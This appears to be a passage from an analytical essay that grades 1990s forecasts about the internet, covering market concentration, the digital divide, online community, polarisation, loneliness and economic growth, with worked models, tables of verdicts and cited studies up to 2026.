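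Lessig's other large miss was about the American government. In the preface to *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, he wrote that a spying network controlled by Washington "is not our future". In the 2006 edition, he changed the passage to allow that "we may well see a spying and invasive Net" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and ruled out only totalitarian control. Snowden's documents, published seven years later, showed that the NSA collected much of its material from American internet companies, which had gathered it for their own business.

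## The "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", 1994, and its critics: dispersed or concentrated power?

Lessig expected online businesses to make the network easier to control, whereas *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) predicted that the network would break up big organisations. Dyson, Gilder and colleagues presented this well-known American manifesto as a "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age". Esther Dyson edited a newsletter on the computer industry, George Gilder wrote about technology, George Keyworth had been President Reagan's science adviser, and Alvin Toffler was a best-selling futurist. Their publisher, the Progress and Freedom Foundation, was a think tank close to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich.

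### An economy without giants

Toffler divided history into three waves, based on farming, industry and knowledge. The manifesto's case for dispersed power runs roughly as follows:

1. Industrial organisations grew large because making millions of identical things is cheap.
2. Computers push the cost of variety towards zero, so standard products lose their advantage.
3. New technology also gives customers other ways to get old services, which exposes monopolies to competition.
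4. Large, centralised organisations therefore break up, and power moves to many small ones.

The "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" argued that "Inexpensive knowledge destroys economies-of-scale." It predicted that bureaucratic organisations would die out and government would shrink, perhaps by half or more.

The "Magna Carta" had some good examples. Fax machines and overnight couriers were taking business from the post office, cable and satellite had ended the dominance of a few television stations, and wireless was about to challenge the local phone company. Its main example was IBM, which had more than half of the world computer market in 1980. Personal computers then created a new market, and start-ups "took on the larger established companies -- and won."

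The "Magna Carta" called for antitrust law to replace price regulation, as quickly as possible, as the check on monopoly in telecommunications. But it also said cable and phone companies should be free to collaborate, because cable already reached almost two-thirds of American homes and the phone companies owned most of the fibre. It called forcing the two industries to compete "socially elitist".

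### Winner, Barbrook and Cameron, and Hall

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, criticised that passage in a 1997 essay on what he called cyberlibertarianism. *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism* (Fernhout, 2010) reproduces long extracts. Winner complained that the manifesto gave enormous firms rights that make sense for individuals. In his reading, its call for "the people" to own cyberspace meant private ownership, mostly by communications companies. He also pointed to the mergers of Disney with ABC and Time Warner with Turner Broadcasting, and asked what had become of the predicted collapse of large, centralised structures.

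Winner had long held this view. *The Whale and the Reactor* (2011), a set of reading notes on his 1986 book of the same name, quotes his forecast that large transnational corporations would gain most from computers. He agreed with the enthusiasts that computers would shift power, but thought they were wrong about who would gain it.

Barbrook and Cameron (1995), two lecturers at the University of Westminster, instead attacked the manifesto's account of history. *The Californian Ideology* described that ideology as a mixture of hippie individualism and free-market economics, held together by the belief that technology would deliver both. They argued that American taxpayers had paid for much of the computer industry, largely through the defence budget, and for the early internet. Their alternative was Minitel, the French network that had gained its first users because the national phone company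 gave away the terminals. They expected a new "apartheid" between the "information-rich" and the "information-poor" if private companies alone built the network.

Justin Hall, a student who published one of the first personal diaries on the Web, worried about advertising. In a 1995 essay quoted by Elon University, he urged friends in business to leave room for people to talk freely about products. Otherwise, he expected companies to send users more personalised mail than their friends did. "They will know us, and they will manipulate us," he wrote, predicting that people would end up hating the internet and themselves.

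None of these critics explained in much detail why a market that was easy to enter would end up with a few giant companies, but an economist did.

### Why cheap copying favours the leader

W. Brian Arthur, of the Santa Fe Institute and Stanford, argued in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996) that coffee growers and software companies operate under different economic rules. A coffee plantation that expands eventually has to use worse land, so its costs rise and rivals survive. In high technology, the company that is ahead tends to get further ahead.

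One reason is the cost of the first copy. According to Arthur, Microsoft spent $50 million on the first disk of Windows and $3 on each later one. If a company sells n copies, then

cost per copy = $50 million / n + $3

The average cost per copy is $53 at one million copies and $4 at 50 million. Suppose two companies have these same costs, and the leader sells ten million copies while its rival sells one million. If both charge $10, the leader makes $20 million and the rival loses $43 million. Contrary to the manifesto's claim, cheap copying does not destroy economies of scale. When an extra copy costs almost nothing, nearly all of the cost is fixed, and a larger company can spread it over more copies.

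Second, many products become more useful as more people use them, the effect behind Metcalfe's law. Arthur added a third reason, which he called "groove-in". People who have learned one system don't want to learn another. He thought a newcomer often had to be two or three times better in some respect to dislodge a leader.

A simple model shows how a small lead can grow. Let two services share a market, and let every user choose again in each round. Call the leader's share s, and let k measure how strongly popularity attracts people:

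next share = sᵏ / (sᵏ + (1 − s)ᵏ)

With k = 2, a service that is twice as popular is four times as attractive. A leader's share of the market then grows from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96% in three rounds. Even a lead of 51% to 49% becomes 93% to 7% after six rounds. With k = 1, the leader stays at 60%. If k is below 1, because people like variety, the lead shrinks. With k = 0.5, the leader's share falls from 60% to 55% after one round and continues towards 50%.

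"Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" is written as though k were below 1 nearly everywhere. That describes songs, novels and handmade furniture fairly well, but not operating systems or auction sites, where buyers and sellers all want to be where the others are.

The "Magna Carta" described start-ups defeating IBM. Arthur, writing about the same industry, described the market settling on Microsoft's DOS, which computer professionals derided, and Microsoft then using its 60 million DOS users to sell Windows. He quoted Gilder's line about "the overthrow of matter", which opens the manifesto, and agreed that wealth was moving from things to ideas, but he thought the new economy would be less stable and more prone to dominance than the old one.

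Arthur did not discuss data, which later became another source of increasing returns. When people click on one search result and ignore another, the search engine uses that choice to improve its rankings. More users therefore mean better results, which attract more users.

### Google and Meta in court

American courts have since examined this mechanism. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google handled about 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing had about 6%. Mehta found that Google gathered as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years. Google also paid $26.3 billion for its position in 2021, mostly to phone makers, phone companies and browser developers that made it the default search engine.

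That case also shows that Arthur was too relaxed about monopoly pricing. He thought it would rarely be a major worry in technology, since companies discount heavily to win a market and then find it hard to raise prices. Search is still free for users, but Mehta found that Google could raise the price of its search advertisements without much fear of losing advertisers.

In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and, to reduce Google's data advantage, ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. He cited the rise of AI chatbots as a reason for restraint. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government also appealed soon afterwards. In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google also held illegal monopolies in two kinds of software that websites use to sell advertising space.

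Meta won its case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not shown that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, currently held a monopoly. Americans were spending only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends and much of the rest watching videos, for which TikTok and YouTube were obvious competitors. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling fits the qualification in Arthur's article that a lock-in lasts only as long as the wave of technology that produced it.

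The online advertising market looks similar. The research firm eMarketer estimated that Google and Meta together took about 55% of American digital advertising in 2017 and 48% in 2022. Their share did fall, but much of what they lost went to Amazon, which is not the kind of small producer that the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" envisioned.

Tim Berners-Lee now shares the critics' complaint. *Beware the cloud of hype*, from The History of the Web, quotes him describing a Web "dominated by the self-interest of several corporations".

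### Many producers, few gatekeepers

The manifesto was much more accurate about who would make things. Independent sellers accounted for 3% of the value of physical goods sold on Amazon in 1999 and 58% in 2018, according to Jeff Bezos, its founder. YouTube said in September 2025 that it had paid more than $100 billion to creators, musicians and media companies over four years. Programmers who mostly never met built Linux, a free operating system that has run all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers since 2017.

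Richard Barbrook emphasized such free work. *The Internet Revolution* (Barbrook and Cameron, 2015) reprints the 1995 essay with an introduction in which Barbrook recalls telling a New York conference that the American military had funded "the only working model of communism in human history: the Internet!" He meant it as a provocation, but people do share an enormous amount online without payment, and neither Winner's essay nor the manifesto discussed this much.

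Most of these producers still reach the public through a large company. YouTube usually keeps 45% of the advertising revenue from a creator's long videos. In a 2023 lawsuit, the FTC alleged that many Amazon sellers pay the company close to half of their revenue in fees, which Amazon disputes. Google built Android on Linux and gives the basic system away, but controls the app store that most Android users depend on.

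Esther Dyson came close to explaining this arrangement. In a 1995 article for *Wired*, quoted by Elon University, she expected the number of suppliers to explode and creators to "fight to attract attention and get paid". She did not add that when millions of suppliers compete for scarce attention, whoever directs that attention has power over all of them. Dispersed production and concentrated distribution are therefore compatible, since having many small producers makes a search engine or a marketplace valuable.

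### Verdicts on power

None of these claims had a firm date, so they again get about thirty years.

| Forecaster | Claim | Kind | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dyson and colleagues | Local phone companies and television stations face real competition | Effect | Mobile phones, cable and streaming provided it | Right |
| Dyson and colleagues | Cheap knowledge destroys economies of scale | Effect | It strengthened them in search and software | Wrong |
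| Dyson and colleagues | The bureaucratic organisation dies | Effect | Amazon alone employs about 1.5 million people | Wrong |
| Dyson and colleagues | Government shrinks by perhaps half | Effect | US federal spending rose from about 20% to 23% of GDP | Wrong |
| Esther Dyson | Suppliers multiply and fight for attention | Use | Both happened | Right |
| Winner | Large transnational corporations gain most | Effect | Giants gained most, but many had been start-ups | Partly right |
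| Hall | Products send people more personalised mail than people do | Use | True of most e-mail inboxes | Right |
| Hall | Advertisers know users and manipulate them | Effect | They know a great deal, but their influence is harder to measure | Partly right |
| Hall | People end up hating the internet | Effect | Most users still think it is good for them | Wrong |
| Arthur | Leaders in technology markets pull away until the next wave | Effect | Search fits well, social media less well | Right |
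| Arthur | Internet banking becomes a contest among a few large networks | Effect | Big banks grew, but thousands of small ones remain | Partly right |

Hall's forecast was conditional, since he thought generous companies could prevent the bad outcome. Few took his advice, so it seems fair to judge the forecast. The last part was clearly too gloomy. In a 2018 Pew survey, 88% of American internet users said the internet had been mostly good for them personally, and 70% said it had been mostly good for society.

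Winner's prediction of concentration was no more accurate than a simple forecast that large companies would dominate the internet as they had dominated broadcasting and telephones. That forecast would also have shared his main error, which was to look for the future giants among existing companies. Time Warner, one of his examples, merged with America Online in 2001, and the combined company lost nearly $99 billion the following year. Google did not exist when Winner published his essay. The "Magna Carta" was right that newcomers could displace established companies, but it did not predict how hard those newcomers would be to displace.

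Arthur did better than this baseline because his mechanism gives some idea of which markets will tip, though it is less useful for predicting how far. The number of American banks and savings institutions fell from about 12,000 in 1995 to about 4,500 in 2024, but the decline began before online banking and still left far more than a few institutions.

### Who is still offline

The critics' largest error, at least about America, was their fear of a lasting split between people with basic internet access and people without it. Barbrook and Cameron expected a privately built network to help divide Americans into hostile, racially defined classes. Richard Sclove, in a 1995 book quoted by Elon University, worried that "technorich" people would lobby senators online while their "technopoor" neighbours could not. According to Pew, about half of American adults used the internet in 2000, and 95%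 did by 2023.

Barbrook and Cameron could reply that the network was never purely private. From 1998 the American government required phone companies to fund discounts worth up to $2.25 billion a year for connecting schools and libraries. The discounts probably widened access, but falling prices and cheap smartphones seem to have done much more. Gaps in quality have lasted longer than gaps in access. In 2023, 57% of adults in households earning under $30,000 had broadband at home, compared with 95% in households earning $100,000 or more.

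Worldwide, the fear was partly right. The number of users grew by about 200 million between 2025 and 2026, according to ITU, but most people in low-income countries are still offline. Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives more detail from the same ITU figures:

| Group | Share using the internet, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
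| Aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| All other ages | 74% |
| Towns and cities | 82% |
| Rural areas | 63% |

The gap between men and women is now fairly small, and the gap between urban and rural areas has narrowed but is still wide. The differences between countries are much larger, including in the kind of connection people can get. 5G mobile networks cover 86% of the population in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones.

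Lack of coverage is no longer the main reason people are offline. Wang reports that about 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile signal, which leaves only about 250 million people outside it. Even if all of them are offline, some 1.75 billion others are offline in places that have coverage. Many of them presumably can't afford a device or a data plan, or don't know how to use one. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. France closed Minitel in 2012, but the free terminals that Barbrook and Cameron admired addressed this kind of problem.

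## Howard Rheingold, 1993, and the "Cyberbalkans" paper, 1996: community, division and loneliness

Minitel succeeded partly because its terminals were free. Howard Rheingold, a writer from Mill Valley, California, thought the French network also did well because people could use it to chat. Similar services in Britain and America that offered little more than information on a screen had failed. In *The Virtual Community*, Rheingold (1993) saw the company of other people as the main attraction of going online. Three years later, two MIT researchers asked whose company people would choose online, and whether their choices would create one large community or many small ones with little contact between them.

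### Hopes and warnings

Rheingold wrote from experience. Late one evening in 1986, his two-year-old daughter had a tick on her scalp, so he asked for advice on the WELL, a small discussion service near San Francisco. A doctor there answered within minutes, and Rheingold had removed the tick before the paediatrician's office called back. He used the term "virtual community" for groups whose members talk for long enough, and with enough feeling, to form personal relationships.

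Rheingold hoped such groups might revive democracy by letting citizens talk to each other without going through broadcasters and newspaper owners. He admitted to being one of the "cheerleaders" for this idea, but he gave his last chapter to its critics, including Langdon Winner, and wrote that it was too early to tell which side was right. In a 1992 essay quoted by Elon University, he had already wondered whether electronic democracy would turn out to be "a brilliant piece of disinfotainment".

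The main example in that chapter is Prodigy, an online service on which IBM and Sears had reportedly spent $1 billion. Members paid a flat monthly fee for games, airline bookings and discussion forums, and saw a strip of advertising along the bottom of the screen. Prodigy's staff read the public messages, deleted the offensive ones and stopped open discussion of the company's policies. When members moved that discussion to e-mail, Prodigy limited them to 30 free messages a month and charged 25 cents for each additional one.

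Rheingold expected many people to give up their privacy voluntarily, letting a company monitor them in return for money or free hours online. His one passage that begins "I predict" is conditional. If totalitarians ever took over, he wrote, they would start by letting people sell themselves to their televisions and letting supermarkets sell records of what their customers bought, while outlawing the means people could use to protect themselves.

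| Rheingold's claim | Kind | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People form friendships and help each other online | Use | Both are common | Right |
| Virtual communities revive democracy | Effect | He said only that they could | Too vague to score |
| Online services keep selling their users' attention to advertisers | Use | Google and Facebook grew rich this way | Right |
| Many people trade privacy for cheap or free services | Use | Most users of free services do | Right |
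| Advertisers tailor television commercials to each household | Technology | Streaming and cable companies offer this | Right |
| A few large companies dominate the network | Effect | He asked "what if" and gave no forecast | Too vague to score |

Rheingold's forecast that services would keep selling attention needed little foresight, because Prodigy already did so and magazines had done it for decades. He deserves more credit for his forecast about privacy. Two years later, Clifford Stoll still thought the cost of gathering information would protect people, but Rheingold had already noticed that the cost was falling and that companies were willing to pay it.

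Rheingold later became more careful about the word "community". In the online discussion *Howard Rheingold* (Slesinsky and Rheingold, 2000), he said that not every online social network is a place where people party and eat together.

### Choosing one's neighbours

In *Electronic Communities* (1996), Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson doubted that better connections would automatically produce a "global village". In the subtitle, they raised the possibility that the result might be "Cyberbalkans" instead. Mountains had helped to divide the peoples of the Balkans, and the two researchers thought preferences could divide people online in the same way.

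The "Cyberbalkans" paper starts from a limit on attention. By May 1996 the search engine AltaVista had indexed more than 33 million pages and articles. In the longer 1997 version, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson wrote that someone reading a page every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than five years to read one month's additions. Attention also limits contact between people, since each user can deal with only a few dozen others in a typical day, however many the network connects.

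Before the network, those few dozen were mostly people who lived nearby. A baker in a small town talked to the butcher and the brewer because they lived there. The network removes the distance but not the limit on attention, so people have to choose their contacts in some other way, and many will choose by interest. The baker can now spend every evening talking to other bakers. People will end up more separate if their tastes are narrower than the mix of people who lived nearby, and more mixed if their tastes are broader.

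In a small example, Ann and Carol play chess, Bob and Dan follow football, and all four live in a remote town. Each starts with one unit of knowledge about their own subject and has time to learn one more unit from other people. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson represent each person's knowledge as a list of numbers, one per topic, and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists. The cosine is 1 if two people know the same things in the same proportions and 0 if their knowledge doesn't overlap.

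Suppose everyone spends a share p of their learning time on their own subject. Ann ends up with 1 + p units of chess and 1 − p of football, and Bob has the reverse, so

similarity = (1 − p²) / (1 + p²)

In the town, Ann divides her time equally among her three neighbours. Only Carol plays chess, so p is one third. Once the town is online, Ann can find as many chess players or football fans as she likes, and p depends only on her taste.

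| Situation | Share of time on own subject | Similarity of Ann and Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the town | 1/3 | 0.80 |
| Online, everyone prefers variety | 1/5 | 0.92 |
| Online, everyone splits their time evenly | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| Online, everyone mostly prefers their own subject | 3/4 | 0.28 |
| Online, everyone wants only their own subject | 1 | 0 |

Splitting one's time evenly is still narrower than life in the town, where two out of three neighbours had the other interest. More free time doesn't help if people spend all of it on the same subject. In the paper's example, twelve people of three types swap a mixed set of neighbours for people like themselves, and average similarity falls from 0.77 to 0.27.

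Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson describe two ways the gap could widen. Tastes can narrow with use, as when someone with a general interest in wine comes to care only about fine burgundy. Experts may also fill their time with other experts, which shuts beginners out even if nobody has anything against them.

This forecast is conditional. The paper states that "no single scenario is inevitable", and that the same technology would bring people together if they preferred variety. Even the abstract of the 2005 journal version, *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?*, uses "can" rather than "will". The conditional claim is also close to a mathematical truth, so the paper deserves little credit for being right about it. It does deserve credit for working out what to measure, which is how people's contacts online compare with the ones they would otherwise have had.

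Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, turned the possibility into a popular warning in *Republic.com* (2001). He started from Negroponte's personalised newspaper and argued that democracy needs citizens to come across views they did not choose. If they filtered their news, he argued, they would mostly hear their own opinions repeated. He also drew on a finding from psychology that a group's existing leaning tends to grow stronger after discussion. His warning therefore has two parts, separation and polarisation, and the first could happen without the second.

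### Separation

The best measurements come from Facebook's own records. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult users in the United States in summer 2020, when about 231 million people used the service each month. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and the researchers measured how much of each feed came from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side.

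The median user got 50.4% of their feed from their own side, 14.7% from the other side, and the rest from sources in between. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from their own side, and a slightly larger share of users got less than a quarter from it.

People therefore saw far more from their own side than from the other, but few were in anything close to a complete echo chamber. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, so a "like-minded source" could easily be a relative who posted holiday photographs.

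These figures lack the comparison with offline life that the Cyberbalkans model requires, since families, workplaces and neighbourhoods also lean one way politically. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro made that comparison for American news in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011). They found that online audiences were more politically separated than audiences for most offline news, but clearly less so than people's face-to-face contacts with neighbours, colleagues and family. This may have changed since, because most people at the time did not yet get their news from a feed.

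The forecast of separation was partly right. Scattered groups found each other, including the militias that Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson mentioned in 1997, and a substantial minority of Facebook users saw little from the other side. But it is not clear that the typical user encountered a narrower range of views online than in town.

### Polarisation

Americans were becoming more hostile to the other party before the Web existed, so someone who extended that trend would have predicted more division as accurately as Sunstein, whose distinctive claim was about its cause. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) report in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* that in 1960 about 5% of Republicans and Democrats said they would be displeased if their child married someone from the other party. By 2010, nearly half of Republicans and over 30% of Democrats said they would be unhappy about it.

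Boxell and colleagues tested that claim by comparing age groups. If the internet were the main cause, polarisation should have risen fastest among the people who used it most. In 2012 about 80% of Americans aged 18 to 39 used social media, compared with less than 20% of those aged 75 and over. The researchers built an index from nine measures of polarisation, such as how coldly people rate the other party and how often they vote for the same party in every race. Between 1996 and 2012 the index rose by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over and by 0.05 among adults under 40.

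The published version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017), uses eight measures, includes the 2016 election and reaches the same conclusion. According to Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017), hostility between the parties grew three times as fast among people over 65 as among those aged 18 to 39.

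This is good evidence against the internet as the main cause, at least in the United States up to 2016, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role. Social media might have polarised the young while something else polarised the old. Or arguments that began online might have reached people who never went online, by changing how politicians and broadcasters behaved. Boxell and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

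Research on internet users looks worse for the internet. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022) found that most studies link digital media to more polarisation, including most of those designed to identify causes. But some of the causal studies fit badly with Sunstein's mechanism. In one experiment, showing Twitter users opposing views made them more polarised, while in another, giving Facebook users news from the other side made them less hostile.

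Meta let academics test the mechanism on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, under an agreement that it could not block the results. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, posts from like-minded sources fell to about 36% of the treated users' feeds for three months, compared with about 54% in the control group. Among the 23,377 participants, the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. Other experiments in the project cut back reshared posts, removed political advertisements or restored a chronological feed, and these didn't change polarisation either.

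However, the participants had been using Facebook long before the experiment started, so any harm might already have been done. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching the algorithm on for people who had previously avoided it moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no effect on political attitudes.

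This seems to be because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only removes an algorithm can miss this effect. Hostility between the parties did not change in either direction, so this is evidence that feeds can persuade people, but it doesn't show that they divide them.

Hostile posts may matter more than like-minded sources. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 election campaign. An AI language model picked out posts that were hostile to the other party or supported undemocratic practices. A browser extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

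After a week, people who saw fewer such posts rated the other side 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain calls a two-degree change meaningful because it equals about three years of the national trend. But the margin of error around each estimate nearly includes zero. Cutting exposure by 91% and raising it by 23% also had effects of about the same size, which is a little odd.

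In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test. They tried five new ways of ranking posts on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the same election. One version moved constructive posts up and insults down, and another added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the five reduced an index of hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, which would undo about two and a half years of its long-run widening.

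That effect is small and only just passes the usual statistical test. It does not contradict the Facebook result, because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and this one is less than a quarter of that size.

None of these experiments can show what would happen if everybody's feed changed at once. Politicians and journalists write for the feeds that exist, and they might write differently if those feeds changed. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform adopted their rankings, but nobody has tested this.

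Sunstein's forecast of polarisation was also partly right, because feeds full of hostile posts seem to make people somewhat more hostile. But the comparison of age groups makes it unlikely that the internet was the main cause of polarisation, and the experiments give little support to his idea that separation causes it.

### Loneliness

Rheingold found company online, but Stoll claimed that networks isolate people. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson reasoned that they might, because time spent with an online community leaves less time for neighbours or family. They quoted a psychologist in Peru who had become "obsessed" with the internet and was spending all his free time on it.

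Robert Kraut and colleagues were among the first to test this on ordinary households. For *Internet Paradox* (1998), they followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles, and feel lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because the participants used the internet largely to communicate, which usually makes people feel better.

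The study had no comparison group without internet access, and the effects were small. Kraut and colleagues later checked their findings, which few forecasters of the period did. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reported on 208 people about three years later, drawn from the same larger group as the original 169. Most of the harm had faded. The researchers also followed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In that group, internet use was mostly associated with better social lives and well-being. Extraverts and people with plenty of support gained the most, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

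One plausible explanation for the change is that many more of the participants' friends and relatives had gone online by then. In 1995, people who spent an evening on the internet often spent it with strangers. If this explanation is right, the first study accurately measured a temporary condition, and anyone who treated it as a permanent feature of the internet made the same mistake as Stoll did with online shopping.

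Later experiments suggest that social media does some harm on average. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of the best-known studies. Leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections improved people's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A similar break before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06. Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 worsened students' mental health by 0.085.

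An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The harm is small, but it appears both in studies of people who left the platform and in studies of what happened when it first arrived. These studies mostly measured mood and symptoms, though, and loneliness is only one possible cause of either.

Changing the feed without taking people off the platform has given less consistent results. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found any effect on well-being. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a six-week experiment in which a browser extension hid posts and comments that software had rated as toxic. Contrary to what most people would expect, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34 among 664 users.

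Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had no such effect, so the shorter feed alone was not the cause. The researchers think that even rude posts tell people what their friends are talking about, and that hiding them takes away some companionship. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, which would support Rheingold's view of why people go online. But the sample was small, and one of the five rankings in the much larger study by Stray and colleagues also moved toxic posts down. Moving posts down is milder than hiding them, which might explain why the results differed. Researchers should repeat the experiment before platforms act on it.

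The fiercest argument in 2025 and 2026 has been about teenagers. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* the same year that most studies find no effect or a small one, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more.

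Haidt's side can cite the experiments in which people felt better after leaving Facebook. Critics can answer that effects of less than a tenth of a standard deviation are far too small to explain a large national rise. Neither argument is decisive, because the participants were adults or college students, and because removing one person from a platform differs from removing a whole school class, whose members could then spend time together elsewhere. Australia's ban for under-16s might eventually provide better evidence, if enough teenagers comply.

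Stoll's claim that networks isolate people also seems partly right, though this verdict is less certain than the other two. Some people do seem to have become lonelier or unhappier, and using social media is probably slightly bad for people on average. But in the one early study that found the harm he expected, most of it had faded when the researchers checked again.

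## "The Long Boom", 1997, and Paul Krugman, 1998: how much growth?

Rheingold and Sunstein wrote about how the internet would change the company people kept and their politics, while other forecasters of the late 1990s tried to predict how much richer it would make everyone. In July 1997 the cover of *Wired* announced "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world". Peter Schwartz, a futurist and founder of the consulting firm Global Business Network, and Peter Leyden, an editor at the magazine, wrote the article inside, "The Long Boom". Eleven months later the MIT economist Paul Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, predicted that the internet would matter about as much to the economy as the fax machine.

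### Doubling every twelve years

Schwartz and Leyden's case for the boom runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers and telecommunications make workers more productive, so growth speeds up from the mid-1990s.
2. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and clean energy arrive in turn and keep the growth going.
3. Other countries deregulate, privatise and open up to trade in order to share in it.
4. Prosperity makes people more generous and less warlike, so the world stays open and the boom continues.

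They thought this "could eventually double the world's economy every dozen years". The phrase survived into the paperback of the book that grew out of the article, *The Long Boom* (Schwartz, Leyden and Hyatt, 2001). To turn it into a yearly growth rate g, solve

(1 + g)¹² = 2, which gives g = 2^(1/12) − 1 ≈ 5.9%

World Bank figures in Worldometer's *Global Real GDP* put the world economy at $43.5 trillion in 1997 and $82.7 trillion in 2020, both in 2015 prices. So the actual rate was

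g = (82.7 / 43.5)^(1/23) − 1 ≈ 2.8%

At 2.8% a year, an economy takes about 25 years to double. The table also includes a baseline in which growth continues at the average rate of the previous 23 years.

| | Growth a year | Doubling time | World economy in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Long Boom | 5.9% | 12 years | $164 trillion |
| The trend of 1974–97 continues | 3.0% | 23 years | $87 trillion |
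| What happened | 2.8% | 25 years | $83 trillion |

The "Long Boom" forecast is twice the actual figure, while the trend forecast is only 5% too high. The pandemic makes 2020 an unfavorable year to end the comparison, but ending it in 2019 improves the trend forecast more than Schwartz and Leyden's. The trend forecast for 2019 was within about 1% of the actual figure.

The choice of measure matters more. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights countries by what their money buys at home, which gives more weight to fast-growing countries such as China and India. In its series, in DBnomics' *World*, growth averages 3.4% a year from 1997 to 2020, enough to double the world economy in a little over 20 years. Growth between 1997 and the pandemic peaked at just under 5.6% in 2007, still below the rate that Schwartz and Leyden thought the world could sustain.

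The word "eventually" allows for fast growth that started late. The book also offered a lower target. Knowledge at Wharton's review of the 1999 edition quotes "sustainable growth rates of between 4% and 6%". On the IMF's measure, growth averaged about 4% in the best twelve-year stretch after 1997, so the most favorable reading is that the world reached the bottom of that range for a while.

### Fifteen dated claims

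Schwartz and Leyden attached dates to a great many of their predictions, which is to their credit.

| Kind | Claim | Date given | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Scientists finish mapping the human genome | 2001 | A draft in 2001, the finished version in 2003 | Right but late |
| Technology | Teledesic's satellites carry the internet everywhere | 2002 | The company stopped work that October | Wrong |
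| Technology | Connections fast enough for video are common in rich countries | 2005 | About a third of American adults had broadband at home | Right |
| Technology | Intel builds a chip with a billion transistors | 2010 | It did so in 2005 | Right |
| Technology | Doctors have a perfected gene therapy for cancer | 2012 | First US approval in 2017, for one leukaemia | Partly right |
| Technology | Humans land on Mars | 2020 | Nobody has gone | Wrong |
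| Use | Shoppers accept electronic cash | 1998 | They used credit cards | Wrong |
| Use | Online sales reach $10 billion | 2000 | $29 billion | Right |
| Use | A fifth of Americans buy groceries online | 2005 | Common only after the pandemic began | Right but late |
| Use | Videophones catch on | 2005 | Common in the 2010s | Right but late |
| Use | Most new cars run on hydrogen | 2020 | Well under 1% did | Wrong |
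| Effect | Growth ends the US budget deficit | 2000 | Surpluses from 1998 to 2001, deficits ever since | Partly right |
| Effect | Russia has a sound market economy | 2005 | It was growing fast, largely on oil | Partly right |
| Effect | The US economy keeps growing at 4% a year | To 2020 | It did until 2000, then averaged about 2% | Wrong |
| Effect | The world economy grows fast enough to double in 12 years | To 2020 | It took about twice as long | Wrong |

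Three of the fifteen claims were right, three were right but late, three were partly right and six were wrong. None of the four claims about effects came fully true.

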